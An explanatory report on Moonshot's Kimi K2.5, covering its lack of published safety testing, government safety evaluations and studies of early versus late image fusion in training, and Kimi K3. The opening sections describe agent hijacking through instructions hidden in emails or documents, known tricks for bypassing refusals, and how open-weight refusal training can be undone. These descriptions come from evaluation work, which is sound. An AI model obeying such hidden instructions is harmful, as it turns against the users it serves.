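Moonshot's technical report has no section on safety training and no safety tests. It doesn't list refusing dangerous requests among the qualities for its reward models. Moonshot may have done safety training without describing it. The closest thing to a safety test in the table is CyberGym, where a model must find a known weakness in real software from a general description of that weakness. Moonshot presents this as a useful skill. K2.5 scored 41.3 and Claude Opus 4.5 scored 50.6.

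A 2026 paper, *An Independent Safety Evaluation of Kimi K2.5*, evaluates the released model itself. The safety results published by government institutes are for related models and apply only partly to K2.5.

CAISI tested K2 Thinking for censorship by asking it politically sensitive questions in four languages and measuring how often its answers agreed with Chinese Communist Party talking points. The rate was about 26% in Chinese, similar to the most censored model CAISI had tested, but 7% in English and minimal in Spanish and Arabic. K2.5 could have inherited some of this tendency, because Moonshot used K2 Thinking to write part of K2.5's fine-tuning data.

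For its July 2026 report on GLM-5.2, a model from the Chinese company Z.ai, CAISI also tested the security and safeguards of K2.6, a later Moonshot model than K2.5. CAISI sent the models harmful requests about cyberattacks and sensitive questions about biology, both directly and with publicly known tricks for getting around refusals. It also tested agent hijacking, in which an attacker hides instructions in an email or document that the agent reads during a task. GLM-5.2 answered sensitive biology questions much more often than the American models but less often than the other Chinese models in the test. It also seemed more resistant to hijacking than the other open-weight models. K2.6 apparently did worse than GLM-5.2 on both counts, but K2.5's safeguards may be different.

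Refusals matter less for a model like K2.5 because anyone can download the weights and change them. *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?*, a 2026 study by the UK AI Security Institute (AISI), explains that a company running a closed model can monitor its use, block suspicious requests, ban users and withdraw the model, but it can't do this with copies that other people run themselves. The downloaded weights still include the effects of refusal training, but people who have them can often undo those effects easily. CAISI likewise treats its results as a lower bound on misuse, since it tested only what attackers can achieve through prompts.

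AISI tested GLM-5.2 and DeepSeek V4 Pro on hacking tasks and simulated attacks on company networks. The two models performed about as well as closed models released four to seven months earlier. For open-weight models from the first nine months of 2025, the lag had been six to ten months. K2.5 came out between these two groups, so it probably lagged by several months too. Its CyberGym score is consistent with this, since it was below that of a closed model from November 2025. AISI regards the lag as time for defenders to prepare, because nobody can recall weights once they are public. By July 2026, people were now concerned about Moonshot's next large model, Kimi K3. UK AISI / CAISI (2026) jointly assessed its cyber capabilities before Moonshot was due to release the weights.

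## Later experiments on early fusion, and Moonshot's next models

In the second half of 2026, Meta and the Japanese company Noetra each published a controlled study of when to add images to a language model's training. Both studies cite K2.5 as an example of early fusion, though the term describes only part of how the model was trained.

### Whether K2.5 counts as early fusion

Moonshot mixed text and vision at a constant ratio only during the joint run, which began about halfway through the language model's training, although *Kimi K2.5* says it did so "throughout the entire training process".

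In Noetra's study, Liew and colleagues use "early fusion" only for runs that include images from the first step, and they count image training that continues from a text model as late fusion. Meta's *Towards Physics of Multimodal Pretraining* also defines early fusion as adding vision at the start of training. In its largest comparison, the late-fusion model began receiving images after 60% of training. K2.5 began receiving them after about 50%, which is closer to that model than to the early-fusion one.

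K2.5 isn't a typical late-fusion model either, because after adding images it trained on more than seven times as many tokens as Qwen3-VL did. The looser term "native multimodality" fits K2.5's joint training run better. KrASIA's news article *Kimi K3 and DeepSeek V4 expose widening divide over native multimodality* uses the term for training on images, text and other data together.

"Early" therefore describes the best schedule in Moonshot's ablation, and perhaps the joint run, but not K2.5's training as a whole. Results for models that were first trained on text alone are more relevant to K2.5 than results for models that trained on images from the start.

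### Meta's timing experiment

Meta trained models with 2.3 billion parameters on 1 trillion tokens each. The models learned to describe images and, unlike K2.5, to generate them. Each run began with up to 800 billion tokens of text alone, then used equal amounts of text and visual data until the end.

| Text-only tokens at the start | Mixed tokens | Text in total | Visual data in total |
|---|---|---|---|
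| 0 | 1,000 billion | 500 billion | 500 billion |
| 200 billion | 800 billion | 600 billion | 400 billion |
| 400 billion | 600 billion | 700 billion | 300 billion |
| 600 billion | 400 billion | 800 billion | 200 billion |
| 800 billion | 200 billion | 900 billion | 100 billion |

Meta then fine-tuned every model on the same visual instructions and ran 16 visual tests on each. The later images had been added to training, the worse the models did at general perception, reading text and charts, and spatial tasks such as counting. They also generated worse images. Text scores improved with a longer text-only phase, but barely changed between 600 billion and 800 billion tokens.

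The decline in vision is hard to attribute to timing because the latest model had only a fifth as much visual data as the earliest. The text result is more informative. The latest model was trained on 400 billion more text tokens than the earliest, but the last part of that extra text barely improved it.

In a related experiment, Meta kept the amounts of data fixed and changed only the order, training on text, captioning and image generation one after another in all six possible orders. None of these orders, including those that began with images, matched a fully mixed run on visual tasks. Replaying a little of the earlier data helped only slightly. These results suggest that training on images first and text alone afterwards, which Moonshot's ablation did not test, would have done poorly. They also support Moonshot's decision to keep images in K2.5's mix until the end.

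Meta also tested the vision ratio separately from timing, which Moonshot's ablation couldn't do. In another set of 1-trillion-token runs, Meta trained all the models on images from the start and varied only the vision ratio.

| Visual share of the data | Average visual score | Text accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| 90% | 32.7 | 41.9 |
| 70% | 35.0 | 45.0 |
| 50% | 37.0 | 46.6 |
| 30% | 38.1 | 47.0 |
| 10% | 35.8 | 48.1 |

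The model trained on 30% visual data scored higher on visual tests than the one trained on 90%. Scores for neighbouring mixes sometimes differ by a point or more without a clear pattern, so the exact best ratio is uncertain. But very high ratios were clearly worse, which is good independent support for Moonshot's choice of a moderate ratio.

The study gives less support to Moonshot's claim that joint training improves both vision and text. Meta kept the text fixed at 50 billion tokens and added up to 200 billion tokens of captioned images. Text scores fell slightly, which Meta attributes mainly to the difference between captions and ordinary prose. K2.5's joint run lacked this kind of control, though Meta's experiment was far smaller and used up to 80% visual data. Adding text to a fixed amount of visual data, however, raised scores in every group of visual tests, so K2's long text training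 probably helped K2.5 learn from images.

### Four measurements of "vision laziness"

Meta then looked inside the models to find out why adding images late might work less well. It took checkpoints from after 0, 200, 400, 600 and 800 billion tokens of text and trained each on 200 billion more tokens, half of them visual, so every model had the same amount of visual data. Each model had a separate feed-forward network for image tokens, which started from random weights in every run. Any difference in that network had to come from the training after Meta added images.

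| Measurement | What Meta recorded |
|---|---|
| Activity during training | Average size of the image network's activations over 100,000 training steps |
| Image markers | Length of the vectors for the two special tokens that mark where an image begins and ends |
| Activity in use | Average size of the numbers the image network produces when the finished model processes an image |
| Attention | Share of attention that text tokens give to the image when the model writes a caption |

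(For image generation, the attention measurement covers how much the parts of an image attend to each other.) All four fell as the text-only phase got longer. Meta calls this "vision laziness" and attributes it to a shortcut: a model that already predicts text well can often guess a caption from the words so far, so training does less to make it use the image. For example, "horse" and "bicycle" are both likely after "a man riding a", even without the picture.

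The attention result is the most direct evidence for this explanation. The two activity measurements are harder to interpret. The image network adds its output to each token's vector, so a smaller output changes the vector less, but even a small change can carry useful information.

Weight decay may be a simpler explanation for the image markers. Meta used it in training, and text-only data has no images for these tokens to mark. If the decay applied to the tokens' vectors, a longer text phase would have shrunk them before visual training began. Meta also used a single random seed for all its experiments, so the results don't show how much these measurements vary by chance.

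K2.5 could have had a mild form of the same problem. It sometimes ignored images after fine-tuning on text alone, but the fine-tuning itself is an equally plausible cause. K2.5 also had a more favourable balance of training before and after images were added than most of Meta's runs. It was trained on about as many tokens after that point as before, like the Meta model that started from 200 billion text tokens. The one that started from 800 billion had four times as much training before images as after.

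### The check at 13.5 billion parameters

In its largest comparison, Meta trained mixture-of-experts models with 13.5 billion parameters, 1.5 billion active, on 2 trillion tokens. One model received equal amounts of text and visual data from the start. The other received no visual data until the last 40% of training, when a higher proportion was intended to give it the same total.

| Measure | Images from the start | Images after 60% |
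|---|---|---|
| Text accuracy | 52.9 | 51.8 |
| General perception | 51.5 | 49.9 |
| Questions that need knowledge | 38.9 | 37.0 |
| Reading text and charts | 25.2 | 26.2 |
| Vision-centred tasks | 50.1 | 49.5 |
| Average of the four visual groups | 41.4 | 40.7 |

The early model did better on text and on three of the four visual groups. The late model did better on the fourth, reading text and charts, where Moonshot's early schedule had led by 4.2 points. But Meta's images were only 224 by 224 pixels, which makes small print hard to read, so this group is probably a poor guide to K2.5. The average visual gap between the two models was 0.8 points, less than the 1.7 points the early model gained from changing its data mix to 70% text, 25% captioning and 5% image generation.

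There is also a problem with the design as Meta describes it. If visual tokens make up half of the whole run and arrive only in the last 40%, the ratio $r$ during that phase would have to satisfy

$$0.4 \times r = 0.5, \qquad r = 125\%,$$

which is impossible. Either the late run was longer, or the shares don't count tokens, or the late model saw fewer visual tokens. In the last case, some of its disadvantage would again come from having less data. This comparison is therefore modest evidence for early fusion.

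### Noetra's scaling law

Liew and colleagues ran a smaller but more tightly controlled experiment, training models with about 300 million and 1 billion parameters on 56 billion tokens, roughly 31 billion of text and 25 billion of captioned images. As in Moonshot's ablation, the later they introduced images, the larger the share of images in the rest of training. They kept the learning rate constant after a short warm-up, so a falling rate can't explain the differences they found, though it might explain Moonshot's.

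The main results are losses, where lower is better. "Caption loss" measures how well the model predicts a caption from its image.

| Text-only tokens first | Caption share afterwards | Caption loss, 300M | Text loss, 300M | Caption loss, 1B | Text loss, 1B |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 45% | 1.149 | 3.410 | 0.966 | 3.026 |
| 4 billion | 48% | 1.142 | 3.419 | 0.960 | 3.036 |
| 16 billion | 63% | 1.098 | 3.457 | 0.930 | 3.079 |
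| 24 billion | 78% | 1.049 | 3.534 | 0.903 | 3.159 |
| 32 billion | 100% | 0.990 | 6.314 | 0.871 | 5.854 |

Introducing images later in training lowered the caption loss and raised the text loss at both model sizes. The schedule that introduced them last ended with captions alone, and the model lost much of its ability to predict ordinary text, so the 78% schedule is a fairer example of late fusion. For the larger model, the 78% schedule raised the typical probability of the correct caption token from 38% to 41% and lowered the typical probability of the correct text token from 4.9% to 4.2%.

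Liew and colleagues describe these results with a formula that predicts the loss from the amount of data, the mix and the model's size:

$$L = L_0 + \frac{A}{D_{\text{base}}^{\,\alpha}} + \frac{C}{N^{\eta}} \pm \frac{B_0}{N^{\gamma}}\,\rho(R)\,\Phi(D_{\text{after}}).$$

| Part | Meaning |
|---|---|
| $L_0$ | Loss that would remain with unlimited data and an unlimited model |
| $A / D_{\text{base}}^{\,\alpha}$ | Loss that falls as the model reads more useful data |
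| $C / N^{\eta}$ | Loss that falls as the number of parameters $N$ grows |
| $\rho(R)$ | Effect of the share of captions, $R$, after images arrive |
| $\Phi(D_{\text{after}})$ | Build-up of that effect, from 0 towards 1, as training on the new mix continues |
| $B_0 / N^{\gamma}$ | Maximum size of the effect for a model with $N$ parameters |

The last term is positive for text loss and negative for caption loss, because a larger share of captions in the training mix raises the first and lowers the second. The other constants come from fitting the formula to training runs.

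$D_{\text{base}}$ counts each token according to how much it helps. For caption loss, a text token is worth only 1.3% of a caption token. For text loss, a caption token is worth about 44% of a text token. If $T_{\text{cap}}$ and $T_{\text{txt}}$ are the total amounts of captions and text and $w$ is the value of a text token, then for caption loss

$$D_{\text{base}} = T_{\text{cap}} + w\,T_{\text{txt}}.$$

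With fixed amounts of data, this is the same for every schedule. Timing therefore matters only through the last term, which depends mainly on the mix after images arrive:

$$\rho(R) = \frac{kR}{kR + 1 - R}.$$

For text loss, the fitted values are $k = 0.105$ and $B_0 = 0.741$ (for the 300-million-parameter model). When the caption share rises from 45% to 78%, $\rho$ rises from about 0.08 to 0.27. With the build-up factor applied, the formula predicts an increase in text loss of about 0.13, close to the measured 0.125.

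This suggests an answer to the main question Moonshot's ablation left open. In Noetra's formula, a late start raises text loss mostly because it requires a high ratio for the rest of the run. K2.5 didn't have that constraint, because Moonshot added 15 trillion new tokens instead of dividing up a fixed amount. With the same constants, the eventual penalty on text loss would be about 0.01 at a ratio of 10% and 0.05 at 40%. Liew and colleagues caution that the constants may not transfer to other data and models, so these figures are only a rough guide.

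The formula also affects how to interpret the dip in Moonshot's text scores. In the formula, the penalty grows after images are added to training, then levels off but doesn't go away. Meanwhile, the model keeps learning from new data, which lowers its loss. Text scores could therefore return to their level before the dip and still be lower than they would have been without images.

For captions, the advantage of late fusion shrinks as models grow. The fitted exponent $\gamma$ is 0.5, so a model four times as large should have half the gap. The measured gap between the earliest and latest schedules fell 40%, from 0.159 to 0.095, when the model grew about fourfold. The text penalty hardly changed with size. If both trends continued to K2.5's scale, late fusion would have almost no advantage left on captions but would still hurt text. That is a long extrapolation, since the largest model in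 the study had only 3.5 billion parameters.

### Caption loss and visual tests

A lower caption loss didn't lead to better scores on visual tests. To test the models without fine-tuning, Liew and colleagues turned questions into statements and checked which one the model assigned a higher probability. For a photo of a red car, for example, they might compare the probabilities of "The car is red" and "The car is blue".

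On MME, a test of basic perception, the larger model scored 70.6% with the earliest schedule, 70.9% with the 78% schedule and 68.4% with captions alone at the end. On GQA, which asks about objects and their relations, the scores were 41.3%, 41.6% and 42.1%. Most of these differences are too small to rank the schedules. For example, MME had 1,158 pairs of statements, so each score has a standard error of about one point. The tests provide no evidence that late fusion improves visual skill, but they are too imprecise to rule out a small benefit.

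Noetra's results are consequently easier to reconcile with Moonshot's than the losses suggest.

| | Moonshot | Meta, timing | Meta, 13.5B | Noetra |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Training tokens | not disclosed | 1 trillion | 2 trillion | 56 billion |
| Visual share of the whole run | 10% | 50% to 10% | 50% (intended) | about 45% |
| Same visual total in every run | yes | no | intended | yes |
| Main visual measure | test scores | test scores | test scores | caption loss |
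| Early fusion's effect on vision | better | better | mostly better | higher loss, tests unclear |
| Early fusion's effect on text | mostly better | slightly worse | better | lower loss |

Adding images late gives better results only on caption loss. A model trained mostly on captions near the end of training gets very good at predicting them, including their typical length and wording. But tests of visual understanding also require ordinary language skills, which the same training weakens. Moonshot measured test scores, so its early schedule could score higher on vision even if its caption loss was higher. Moonshot also used far less visual data than Noetra, with a ratio of only 50% in the schedule that added images latest, so its late model would have lost less text ability than Noetra's.

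The only text result against early fusion comes from Meta's timing experiment, in which the late-fusion models were trained on more text. All three experiments designed to hold the data fixed found that early fusion improved text performance overall. Vision test scores also tend to favor early fusion, but the effect was large only in Moonshot's ablation, which has the fewest published details.

Developers have since tried early fusion in the strict sense, with images included from the start of training, on long runs. *Youtu-VL 2.0* (2026), a Tencent report, describes a 32-billion-parameter model trained this way on 15.2 trillion tokens. In the early stages, multimodal data made up 10% to 15% of the tokens, similar to the best ratio in Moonshot's ablation. The run shows that early fusion is practical at the scale of K2.5's joint run, but not that it works better than starting from a finished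 text model.

### Kimi K2.6 and Kimi K3

Moonshot announced K2.6 on 21 April 2026, according to *Evaluating Large Language Models as Live Strategic Agents* (2026). In the paper's experiments, language models played the board game Risk against each other with time limits. Kimi played about as well as GPT-4.1 and somewhat worse than Gemini 2.5 Pro, both about a year older. Success in these games depended on quick decisions, so the results are weak evidence of Kimi's coding or vision ability.

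K2.6 apparently kept K2.5's vision encoder design. Aquiles-ai's copy of the K2.6 encoder on Hugging Face, *MoonViT 3D*, loads in the software format for K2.5's vision model. Moonshot may still have trained the weights further.

Kimi K3 was a much larger change. Moonshot AI's *Kimi K3 Tech Blog* announced it on 16 July 2026 as a 2.8-trillion-parameter model with native vision. Neurohive's *Kimi K3 Review* summarises K3's technical report, which gives many of the details missing from K2.5's.

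| | Kimi K2.5 | Kimi K3 |
|---|---|---|
| Total parameters | 1.04 trillion | 2.8 trillion |
| Active parameters | 32 billion | 104 billion |
| Layers | 61 | 93 |
| Experts per layer (chosen per token) | 384 (8) | 896 (16) |
| Attention heads | 64 | 96 |
| Longest input | 262,144 tokens | about 1 million tokens |
| Starting weights of the vision encoder | SigLIP | random |
| Method for long inputs | YaRN | no position encoding |
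| Control of answer length | Toggle | token budgets at three effort levels |

K3's layers differ too much from K2's for Moonshot to have simply continued training K2. Moonshot therefore lacked the practical reason it had with K2.5 for starting with a long text-only phase. According to the *MoonViT V2* model page, the new encoder was trained jointly with the language model. This makes K3 a better candidate than K2.5 for early fusion in the strict sense, although joint training alone doesn't prove that images were present from the first step.

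Several of K2.5's visual methods remain in K3. The encoder has about the same size, the same number of layers and the same patch size, and it still merges patches in two-by-two blocks and combines video frames over time. The main change is that K3's encoder starts from random weights, which avoided the gradient spikes of a SigLIP-based encoder. K2.5's encoder was SigLIP-based, so its joint training may have had such spikes too, but any spikes evidently didn't prevent good visual scores.

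K3 doesn't need YaRN because three of every four layers use Kimi Delta Attention instead of full attention. Kimi Delta Attention keeps a memory of fixed size and updates it with each token. Older content gradually fades from this memory, so the model can infer the order of tokens without a rotary embedding. Every fourth layer still compares each token with all the earlier ones. Moonshot still trained on short sequences first, and raised the length in four stages from about 8,000 tokens to 1 million.

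The first step of post-training also looks similar to K2.5's. Moonshot used specialised models from earlier Kimi generations to write the fine-tuning examples, and checked the examples in several stages with human help. Neurohive's summary doesn't mention zero-vision SFT, so it's unclear whether Moonshot still fine-tuned on text alone.

For reinforcement learning, Moonshot again grouped tasks by ability rather than by input type. It trained nine expert models, one at each of three effort levels (low, high and maximum) for general tasks, general agents and coding agents. An attempt that exceeded its token budget received a reward of −1. Moonshot trained with a large budget first, then reduced it to produce the models that use fewer tokens. With Toggle, Moonshot had trained one model with a single typical length.

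Moonshot then combined the nine experts by distillation, a step that its K2.5 report had left unclear. The final model writes its own answers, and the matching expert scores every token. Apart from a limit on extreme values, the reward for a token is

$$r = \log \frac{\pi_{\text{expert}}}{\pi_{\text{student}}},$$

where each $\pi$ is the probability that model gives the token. If the expert gives it 40% and the student 20%, the reward is log 2, or about 0.69, and training makes the token more likely. If the probabilities are the other way round, the reward is −0.69. This gives the student feedback on every token, whereas K2.5's RL gave a whole answer one score.

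Moonshot reports that K3 reaches the same loss as K2 with about 2.5 times less computation. That figure combines the effects of the new architecture, training recipe and data, so it doesn't show whether earlier or better visual training contributed. K3's weights are public, but Diogenes / Oratis note that the licence is more restrictive than the standard MIT licence.

Moonshot ended its hosted K2.5 service in August 2026, the month after K3's launch. Anyone with a copy of the weights can still run the model or train it further. Cursor, which makes an AI code editor, built its coding model Composer 2 by further training K2.5.
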